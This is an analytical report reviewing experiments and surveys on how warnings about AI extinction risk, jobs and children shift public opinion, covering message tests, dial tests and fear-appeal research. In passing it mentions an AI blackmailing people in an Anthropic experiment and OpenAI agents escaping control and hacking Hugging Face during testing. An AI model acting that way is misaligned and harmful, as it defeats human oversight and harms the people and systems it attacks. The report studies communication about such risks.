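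Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the "distraction hypothesis", the claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms that AI already causes. Critics of the extinction argument often make this claim, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in a *Scientific American* essay that Hoes and Gilardi cite. These critics add that the distraction suits technology companies. For example, a firm whose software discriminates against job applicants would presumably rather discuss a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet than that discrimination.

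If the distraction hypothesis were right, the existential headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms, but only one of the seven ratings in the table fell. In May, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In June, with more people and more answers from each of them, the same rating rose slightly. In February, the existential headlines had made AI seem more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. A person who has just read that AI might escape human control may think of it as more powerful in every way.

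The article's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes was also more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

A critic could accept every number in the table and still hold a version of the hypothesis that concerns how journalists, lawmakers and funders spend their time. People can give every danger a high score, but front pages and parliamentary timetables have limited room. A survey of the public can't settle this version, though a ranking comes closer than ratings because moving one danger up means moving another down. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks, but in the article they judge the hypothesis by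 the ratings.

Still, most of the evidence goes against the simplest version of the claim, that a video about losing control of AI makes its viewers care less about deepfakes or biased hiring software.

### A packet of alarming articles

Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, whereas ControlAI pays for videos that present an argument at some length. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read. They mainly wanted to know whether language that makes AI sound human, such as "the model thinks", changes opinions. To check that a single sitting of reading could change opinions at all, they gave 100 people a frightening set of texts they called the "Doomsday" packet.

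The packet contained excerpts from three published articles: an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail experiment that Drew Spartz made a video about. The readers were Americans with no background in computer science, who earned $16.50 and answered three comprehension questions after each article. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine right, which left 97 people. These readers therefore paid closer attention than most people do when they watch YouTube.

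After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they did not. It was 147,324 for the effect on society and 36.87 for safety testing. Even a very large Bayes factor does not mean that opinions changed a lot. The average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a scale that is four points from end to end, or a tenth of its length.

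Hou and colleagues judged the packet only by how its readers' answers changed between the two surveys. They asked the same question about AI's effect on society both times, but they changed the questions about safety testing. Before reading, people said how far testing could eliminate flaws, keep hackers out and prevent harm to people. Afterwards, they said how far it could prevent harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. People might have expressed less faith in testing on the second set of questions even if they had read nothing.

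The study's other four groups read neutral texts about chatbots or about systems that recommend films and products. These groups are a useful comparison because Hou and colleagues assigned people to the packets at random and everyone answered the same two surveys.

| Rating | Doomsday packet, before and after | Change | Range of changes in the other four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 to 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
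| Safety testing works | 2.17 to 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 to 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

Doomsday readers became less confident in safety testing while every other group became more confident, so the change of questions can't explain their drop. The comparison also makes the packet's effect on both ratings look larger than the before-and-after figures do. But some of the difference between groups may come from the neutral texts, which included an OpenAI press release and a company blog post and may have reassured people a little.

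After reading that AI might seize power, people agreed slightly less than before that humans could lose control of it. The Bayes factor was 0.682, close enough to 1 that the data hardly favour either conclusion, and Hou and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The drop probably came from a change in the questions. The first survey included mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while the second included much stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, and it fell least among the Doomsday readers. The packet may therefore have increased their fear of losing control, even though the stronger statements lowered agreement overall. But Hou and colleagues did not test whether the Doomsday readers' drop differed from the other groups', and the gap between them and one of the chatbot groups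 is small enough to be chance.

Some opinions didn't change. On whether AI will replace human workers, the data were about seven times more probable if the packet had made no difference than if it had made one. The data also favoured no change in how much people blamed users and developers when AI causes harm. The readers apparently didn't become more pessimistic about everything to do with AI, so a creator who wants people to worry about jobs would probably have to address that subject directly.

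In the study's main test, human-sounding language made little or no difference. One version of a text said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". When Hou and colleagues combined the chatbot and recommendation texts, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. They suggest that what a text claims matters more than its style. The result doesn't show that Spartz's use of "murder" makes no difference, because that word changes the accusation as well as making the machine sound human.

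### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped pay for the creators' camp in Berkeley. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections. One was that chatbots learn from human writing and so may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. The format was closer to a podcast interview than to a sponsored segment.

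*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed an anonymous survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80% (midpoints 50% and 70%).

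That 20-point jump in the median overstates how much people's answers changed. The median is the middle person's answer, and a few people changing their minds can move it from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The survey also asked how much people had already heard about the argument, and the answers of those new to it changed the most.

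| Had heard about the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least about the argument responded to it most, which an advocate could take as support for the awareness gap. But the groups are very small, and 60% of the near-newcomers is only nine people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour with a specialist may have changed how much people thought they had known.

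The answers people gave before the talk fit the awareness gap less well. Those who had heard a great deal about the argument did not give significantly higher estimates than those who had heard little, as they should have if hearing it raised estimates permanently. Perhaps hearing the argument for the first time raises people's estimates, but the effect fades as they meet objections. Or the newcomers who attend such a talk may be unusually worried to begin with. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

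The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. When AI researchers were asked a similar question about extinction in a 2023 survey, without the part about unimpeded companies, their median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares's survey had no control group, and both of them had been on stage. They acknowledge that people who have just listened to a talk may feel some pressure to report more alarm, though anonymous answers reduce it.

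### Articles and clips from the news

The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI in newspapers, ran one such survey in December 2022, before most people had tried ChatGPT. It gave 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands a news article or a video about the risk. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The researchers also asked people to name three events that could cause extinction. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% of people ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time.

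The second measure favors the articles, because someone who has just read about AI and extinction can name AI as a cause of extinction simply by remembering the article. The answers people gave before reading are more informative, because nobody had prompted them. In December 2022, only about 7% mentioned AI. In April 2023, after ChatGPT had been in the news for months, 12% of the 350 Americans in the Observatory's follow-up did. This is some of the better evidence for an awareness gap, though it is old and the two samples came from different countries.

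The Observatory found a larger increase after videos than after articles, by 4.8 points on average. But people watched and read different items, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the medium from that of the content. One CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking did far better for its length than the other videos, and his reputation might have impressed people in print too. Participants also considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels.

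The follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news*, examined trust in news outlets. It tested seven articles and clips, each on 50 people. Awareness of AI as a cause of extinction rose in 52% of people after an item from *The Economist*, in 48% after items from CNBC and CNN and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and in around 30% after two Fox News items. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for Fox. The Observatory concludes that reputable outlets are more effective.

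That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. *Time* published two of the articles, and Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate of the risk of extinction by 11 points, while the other raised it by about 4. People presumably trusted the magazine equally in both cases, so something else made the difference, such as the writing or the argument. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. A reader of the earlier study pointed out that Prolific's users are mostly liberal and that 74% voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Such an audience probably distrusts Fox News, and conservatives might well respond to the same clip quite differently.

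Wilson's pilot study used a still weaker measure. After people had read for about three minutes, he asked whether their concern had changed, without having measured it beforehand, and 79% said they had become more concerned. People can't easily tell how their own opinions have changed, and it can seem almost rude to say that a warning they have just read had no effect. Twenty of the hundred participants were also Wilson's friends and relatives. At Harvard, where people answered the same question twice, an hour apart, only a third gave a higher answer the second time. The audiences were different, but much of the difference in results probably comes from how the researchers asked.

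### Warnings to AI experts

People who build AI have had more chances to hear the argument, and a short reading seems to do little to change their views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and randomly gave each one of four short readings. One, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, explained why AI might not do what people intend. Another, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a dramatic near future. The third was an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a baseline.

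Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had no measurably larger effect than the *WIRED* article. Only 87 people finished the readings, about 22 per text. That is too few to detect an effect of the size Hoes and Gilardi found, so the study shows only that experts don't change their minds dramatically.

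One of the experts complained that the reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought it naive to extend a line on a graph into the future. A layperson might find the same graph impressive, which could be why newcomers are easier to persuade. Whether they are persuaded because they lacked information or because they don't know the counterarguments depends on whether the warnings about AI are correct.

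Field favours the first explanation. He found that experts who knew less about AI safety research also worried less. For instance, 41% of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than people) thought we could always just switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read the research. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that trains people for the field and also funded the survey, so they were likely to know the field's terms and be convinced of its importance. When Field gave the less familiar experts something to read, it made no clear difference, although five minutes of reading is a poor test of what studying the subject would do.

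### Video, action and time

Advocates are paying for videos, but nearly all these results come from text. Studies in politics suggest that video and text may differ little in how much they persuade. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two large randomised experiments and found that people believe what they see on video more readily than what they read, but that video is only slightly better at changing their attitudes. In *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*, an AI-generated video changed people's views on foreign policy about as much as a long text. A long text with pictures did marginally better than the video, and a short text did worse than the other three.

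If this holds for AI risk, a sponsored video would change the mind of someone who watches it through about as much as a good article would. Video's advantage would be the number of people who choose to watch. In an experiment, though, people read to the end because someone pays them to. YouTube viewers who find a warning silly or upsetting leave, and those who stay are likely to be already open to it. On the other hand, a survey participant has no relationship with the text, while a viewer may have followed a creator for years. Experiments with news headlines can't measure the effect of that relationship, which is the main thing a sponsor is paying for.

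No experiment found so far has randomly assigned people to watch a creator's video about AI risk and compared them with people who did not. A sponsor could show half the participants the video and the other half an unrelated video by the same creator, then ask everyone the same questions. Paying 1,000 viewers the $16.50 each that Hou and colleagues paid their readers would cost $16,500, about a tenth of what 80,000 Hours spent on its first video, so cost is a poor reason not to run the test.

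Evidence on whether warnings lead people to act is nearly as limited. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is a better sign of commitment than a rating on a scale, but the main text of their article doesn't report how many signed. The other studies measured only opinions. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. These experiments don't contradict them, since a person can raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by ten points without doing anything about it.

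The experiments also leave open how long the effects last, because all of these researchers asked their last question in the same session as the warning or straight after it. The Observatory mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it did not check whether its own did. A project proposed on Manifund would show 200 people a video about AI safety, half of them in an interactive version that makes viewers take decisions, and test their memory immediately and again six months later. Both groups would see a version of the video, so the test would compare two ways of presenting a warning, and it would measure what people remember rather than what they believe. So far, the experiments support only the claim that a few minutes after a warning about AI, usually a written one, people tend to rate the technology as somewhat more dangerous than they did before.

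## Extinction, jobs or children: tests of which warning moves people to act

Most of the experiments on AI warnings compared people's opinions with and without a warning. Campaigners who have decided to warn the public need to compare one warning with another. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation and its partners compared short messages about jobs, children, extinction and other subjects, and concluded that advocates should start with jobs and children.

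On 20 and 21 October, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. The respondents came from five online panels, and the researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

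### Turning choices into scores

The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message a little over three times on average. People who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to nearly all of them, and MaxDiff prevents this by making them choose among them.

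The simplest way to score a message is to count how many times people picked it as best, subtract how many times they picked it as worst, and divide by how many times they saw it. In this invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | (40 − 10) ÷ 100 = +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | (30 − 15) ÷ 100 = +0.15 |
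| Inequality | 20 | 30 | (20 − 30) ÷ 100 = −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | (10 − 45) ÷ 100 = −0.35 |

Researchers often fit a statistical model to the same choices instead, to account for the strength of the other messages each message appeared with.

The four scores add up to zero because every question produces one best and one worst, so some messages must score below zero even if all of them would persuade people. The scores also don't measure how strongly people prefer one message to another. If everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling than the extinction message, jobs would beat extinction every time, and the gap between their scores would be large.

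### Jobs highest, extinction lowest

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. The three messages about children got similar scores, which suggests that the theme works fairly well however a campaigner words it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last overall.

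The mental health theme scored low largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average is zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The theme's overall score is therefore a third of the therapist message's score. A campaigner who looked only at the averages might have given up on mental health because of one odd message.

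The order changed somewhat with age and politics. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Women liked the messages about children more than men did. Even people without children ranked them second. People aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive to messages about inequality, while those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

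Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups. It ranked a little higher among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth of six, still in the bottom half. This age group is the most likely to get its news from social media and video networks, so a creator's audience may be slightly more open to the subject than the country as a whole. But a sample of 1,063 probably contains only 100 to 200 people of that age.

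### What last place means

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their test supports a narrower claim, that respondents found three messages about existential risk less compelling than most of the other 15. Everyone in the test saw a message, so the results can't show whether the extinction messages moved people a little, did nothing or put them off. Three sentences are also a small sample of what a person could say about extinction, as the therapist message shows for mental health. The researchers acknowledge they could test only a few of the possible messages.

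The result also depends on which themes were compared. Jobs and children did best of Seismic's six themes, but those six did not include misinformation, scams or authoritarian control. These three clearly worried people most when Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychology research, asked about 16 possible problems with AI.

MaxDiff also records what people expect would move them to act, which may differ from what they do. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give a reason to doubt the result for jobs. Participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone like that could pick a jobs message as the most compelling every time and still never write to a lawmaker.

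A warning about extinction can score badly on average and still win committed volunteers. If 90 people in 100 find a message ridiculous and the other ten are ready to volunteer, its average score will be very low, but those ten may help a campaign more than 90 people who only agree with it. The Siliconversations video that produced more than 2,000 emails to lawmakers had a title about AI killing the viewer. It shows that the extinction theme can get some people to act, though its viewers had chosen to watch and nobody made a version about jobs for comparison.

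Seismic's partners in the test were Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic had already been arguing for a focus on nearer harms, so the result suits it. But the researchers take extinction seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see the extinction theme fail.

### Rating messages one at a time

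A British test suggests that a warning can rank low and still impress people. Diffusion, which studies public opinion and advises campaigners on what to say, describes the test in its *UK AI Compass*. People rated five short audio messages about AI policy, each on its own. They used a dial to show how persuasive they found a message from moment to moment, from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral, then rated the whole message. YouGov collected the data from 2,911 adults in December 2025, according to *UK Compass*, the web edition of the report.

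| Message | Main demand | Dial after ten seconds | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies must ask and pay to use people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | A public body can test AI systems and switch them off | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | Workers and unions get a say | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term | Keep AI under human control and build safeguards now | 53.9 | 70.4 |
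| Innovation and growth | A flexible approach with clear rules based on risk | 62.5 | 67.1 |

The long-term message, which warned of "runaway risks", came fourth, but its rating was less than two points below that of the message about workers. In a MaxDiff test it would probably have scored below zero. Both these results and Seismic's put jobs ahead of runaway AI, but here the gap looks small.

The long-term message did much worse while people were still listening. Its dial score was the lowest both after ten seconds and at the end of the script, when it was 66.1. The dial and the later rating are separate measures, so the difference between them doesn't show precisely how many people changed their minds. Still, a message that people appreciate only after some thought is a poor fit for TikTok, where they can swipe it away in the first few seconds. It may do better in a long video by a creator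 viewers already like.

Diffusion thinks people did not engage with the long-term message, but dial scores are hard to interpret. Scores in two groups fell below 50 during a passage in the workers message about global corporations replacing British workers. Diffusion says these listeners were rejecting the prospect, not the message. Listeners who heard about runaway AI could have turned the dial down for the same reason.

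The focus groups provide better evidence that some people found the subject silly. One participant called it "scaremongering" and compared it to worries about computers failing in the year 2000. Another said people could simply pull the plug. A campaigner would have to answer these objections, which is hard to do in a 40-second recording.

Diffusion concludes that messages work best when they name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and offer a clear remedy. This is plausible, but the five messages differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show that these features made the difference. The copyright message may have won because people think AI companies are stealing. Wording can also matter a great deal within a theme. The patriotic opening of the workers message raised its dial score by 12 points in ten seconds, but in two of the focus groups, five of nine participants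 objected to the opening, even though people broadly agreed with the message's demand. This is hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' view that the theme matters more than how a campaigner presents it.

### From a forecast to an incident

In Seismic's test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better than warnings about runaway AI, though the two subjects are equally deadly. People already know what a nuclear bomb does, so this is some evidence that the extinction theme suffers more from being unfamiliar than from the scale of the danger. If so, a real incident might help by making the danger more familiar.

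Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups that the research firm held with conservative and liberal Americans, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In the July script, the argument for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The open letters of 2023 relied on the same kind of authority.

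Between the rounds, more details emerged about OpenAI's escaped agents, which had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed like fearmongering to them. Their strong reaction to a relevant fact they had not known is also a small piece of evidence for the awareness gap.

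Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no scores or group sizes. It also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Any of these changes, or news that participants had seen in the meantime, could have made the August script more convincing.

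The August participants also mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks this may be because its script admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which gave people a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the argument look like a blockbuster plot. Both could be right. A film helps people picture a machine that escapes control, and a real incident gives them a reason to think it could happen. But an attack on a company's computers is very different from human extinction, and a listener who goes straight from the Hugging Face incident to *The Terminator* has skipped most of the argument connecting the two.

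The script that worked for both political camps began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described the Hugging Face attack, moved to future catastrophes and ended with specific laws. A creator could use this order to cover both jobs and extinction.

### Messages in favour of AI

Messages used by the AI industry's defenders did poorly in most of these tests. Diffusion's innovation message started strongest of the five but ended with the lowest rating. Engagious tested an optimistic script and reports that participants doubted its promises about health, food production and the economy, and didn't accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

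Neither result fairly tests the strongest argument for AI. Diffusion built the other four messages on its recommended formula of shared values, a villain and a remedy, but did not use it for the innovation message. A company's own writers might have produced a stronger message.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by quoting real people. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal attempts to block state AI laws. Respondents read statements by five public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names. Among voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works "against the working man".

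Fewer people agreed with the statements in favour of AI. Altman's, about faster scientific progress, did best, with 38% agreeing and only 18% disagreeing. 35% agreed with a demand to cut red tape by David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation split people almost evenly, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. The results suggest that the industry has a better argument in medical and scientific discoveries than in the importance of AI itself. But the statements are very different, and it is much easier to agree that engineers should have morals than that AI undermines America. None of the five statements mentioned extinction.

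Hawley's result fits with Seismic's finding about jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) also fits, reporting that 79% of Americans worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of whole industries. A message about the missing plan might help with the problem from Seismic's focus groups, because it gives people something to demand from a politician, whereas a message about their own job may just lead them to take a training course.

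### Naming extinction or starting with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues still want advocates to work on preventing extinction. They hope campaigns about jobs and children will make AI a higher priority for voters, and that advocates can turn this pressure into rules that also cover catastrophic risks. For example, public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A government that had learned to audit chatbots could then audit more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this to how worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into environmental policy, though they don't claim AI will follow the same path.

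People who want a ban on superintelligence, as ControlAI does, can reply that concern about one harm tends to lead to remedies for that harm alone. Toscano and Stone found that 76% of voters want employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Such a law might help workers, but it would not help control a superintelligent system. About 80% want Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Liability could make companies more careful in general, but no one would be left to sue after extinction. Even compulsory tests before release would not prevent harm during the tests themselves, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. And if superintelligence could arrive before 2030, as ControlAI argues, there may not be time to start with jobs or children and raise extinction later.

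Trippenbach and colleagues concede part of this, writing that campaigns on nearer harms could stall once they win parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving governments any real capacity to regulate AI. The plan's success would depend on campaigners and politicians deliberately pushing for broader rules. The message test measured only which sentence people prefer, so it can't show whether campaigners and politicians would do this.

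The surveys only weakly support the idea that concern spreads from one danger to another. Clearer Thinking found that a single underlying factor explained about half of the variation in people's answers about the 16 problems, so someone who worries about one tends to worry about the rest. A viewer who becomes anxious about jobs may therefore become more open to the extinction argument, but the pattern could also arise because anxious people worry about everything. Concern did not spread in the other direction in Hou and colleagues' experiment, where a packet of articles about catastrophe had no apparent effect on whether people expected AI to replace workers.

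Honesty is another argument for talking about extinction. An advocate who believes that AI may kill everyone, but talks only about jobs because jobs test better, is hiding the main reason for the campaign. Viewers then can't judge whether the proposed laws make sense, because a ban that is reasonable as protection against extinction may be excessive as protection against unemployment. They may also feel tricked if they find out later. Defenders of the softer approach can answer that job losses and harm to children are real concerns, and that every campaigner chooses what to mention first. This is a good answer only if the advocates do care about those harms and admit what else they fear when asked. Critics of the extinction argument might suspect that they would lose interest in workers as soon as the audience was ready to hear about superintelligence.

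How much this dispute matters depends on the law an advocate wants. In Engagious' July groups, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious' recommended script includes government safety tests and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, both of which deal directly with loss of control. Advocates who want those measures may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely. A ban on superintelligence would require a much bigger sacrifice, and none of these message tests measured whether people who worry mainly about jobs or children would support one.

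## When frightening messages work and when they backfire

Strictly speaking, a frightening warning backfires only when it has the opposite of its intended effect, such as leaving a viewer less worried than before. But people can also use the word for other failures. A viewer who hears that AI could kill everyone may forget about it, or get upset and close the video. They may believe every word and conclude that nobody can do anything, or decide that the creator is a crank and ignore the next warning too.

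| Result | What the viewer does | How a researcher could tell |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Keeps the same opinion | People who saw the video answer like people who didn't |
| Avoidance | Stops watching, or skips the next video on the subject | Viewing records |
| Helplessness | Accepts the danger but does nothing | Worry rises, but action doesn't, and fewer people think action would help |
| Loss of trust | Thinks less of the creator, or of everyone who warns about AI | Ratings of the speaker, and reactions to a later warning |
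| Backfire | Becomes less worried, or less willing to support rules | Viewers score lower than the comparison group |

The randomised experiments on AI warnings compared average opinions, so they could have detected a strong backfire, and they found no sign of one. They provide much less evidence about the other failures, such as avoidance, which researchers can't observe when they pay people to read to the end. An average can also hide a backfire among a minority. If a warning makes 30 people in 100 a point more worried and 10 a point less worried, the average rises by 0.2 points and the warning looks like a modest success.

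Most of what psychologists know about frightening messages comes from health campaigns and, more recently, climate communication. Applying it to AI relies on an analogy that holds better in some respects than in others.

### Fear with and without something to do

Fear can turn people away from a message. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three such reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. Some people stop paying attention, some become hostile to the person frightening them, and some avoid the subject afterwards by forgetting it or playing it down.

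The extended parallel process model tries to explain why other people respond to the same fear by protecting themselves. According to the model, a person who receives a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest and the message has no effect. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

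According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, people who see a serious threat and a good way to deal with it tend to control the danger, for example by planning to get vaccinated. People who see a serious threat but no good response tend to control their fear instead, by avoiding the message, rejecting it or telling themselves the danger is exaggerated.

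Suppose a creator makes two versions of a one-minute video. In both, she says that companies are building AI systems more intelligent than people, that nobody knows how to control them, and that they could kill everyone within ten years. The first version ends there. In the second, she adds that parliament will soon vote on compulsory safety tests, and she links to a form for writing to a representative that takes two minutes to fill in.

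A viewer who finds extinction far-fetched stops engaging at the first step, so it makes no difference which version they see. The model does predict a difference among viewers who take the threat seriously. Those who see the second version can act, but those who see the first can only get rid of their fear, and the easiest way to do that is to decide that the creator is exaggerating.

Almost anyone can fill in the form, so self-efficacy is high. But response efficacy is much lower, because one email is very unlikely to change the future of AI. ControlAI's British subscribers seem to have sent at least 1,000 emails for each parliamentarian they won over. A vaccine protects the person who takes it whatever everyone else does, whereas an email about AI helps only if many other people write too. A sensible viewer might notice this and feel as helpless as before.

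Campaigners may therefore be tempted to exaggerate the remedy as well as the danger. The title "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" follows the model closely, pairing a deadly threat with a response that sounds effective and absurdly easy. The video produced a lot of emails, which fits the model, though nobody tested it against a version without the request. The title is obviously half a joke, but a serious campaign that promised as much for one email would disappoint its supporters.

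No experiment found so far has compared an AI warning that gives viewers something to do with the same warning on its own. Even in health research, some of the evidence for adding an action to a warning is thin. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* tested four warnings on young people, and only the one that combined high threat with high efficacy made e-cigarettes seem significantly more threatening. Its p-value was 0.045, just under the 0.05 threshold. Even if none of the four warnings had any effect, the chance of at least one passing that threshold would be about 19%.

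### What the pooled health studies found

Health organisations disagree about whether to frighten people. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Researchers have also argued about fear appeals for decades, and critics such as Kok and colleagues say that these messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

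In contrast, the largest meta-analysis found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. That puts the average person who received the frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. Messages worked better when they told people what to do, and when they asked for a single act rather than a repeated one. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

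That last result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the extended parallel process model, in which fear without a remedy makes people reject the message. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) was much stricter about which studies it included, using only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In this small group of studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, which is closer to the model's prediction.

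Both results could be right if fear changes what people think more easily than what they do. The evidence on vaccination suggests this. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, and made people more likely to look for information or talk about the subject. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and about the same share of people got vaccinated either way.

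Another result that people cite against fear appeals is weaker evidence than it looks. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* mentions a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded people more than messages about the losses from failing to prevent it. The article treats messages about losses as fear appeals, but a leaflet can mention a loss without frightening anyone, and "you will miss out on protection" is much less alarming than "everyone dies".

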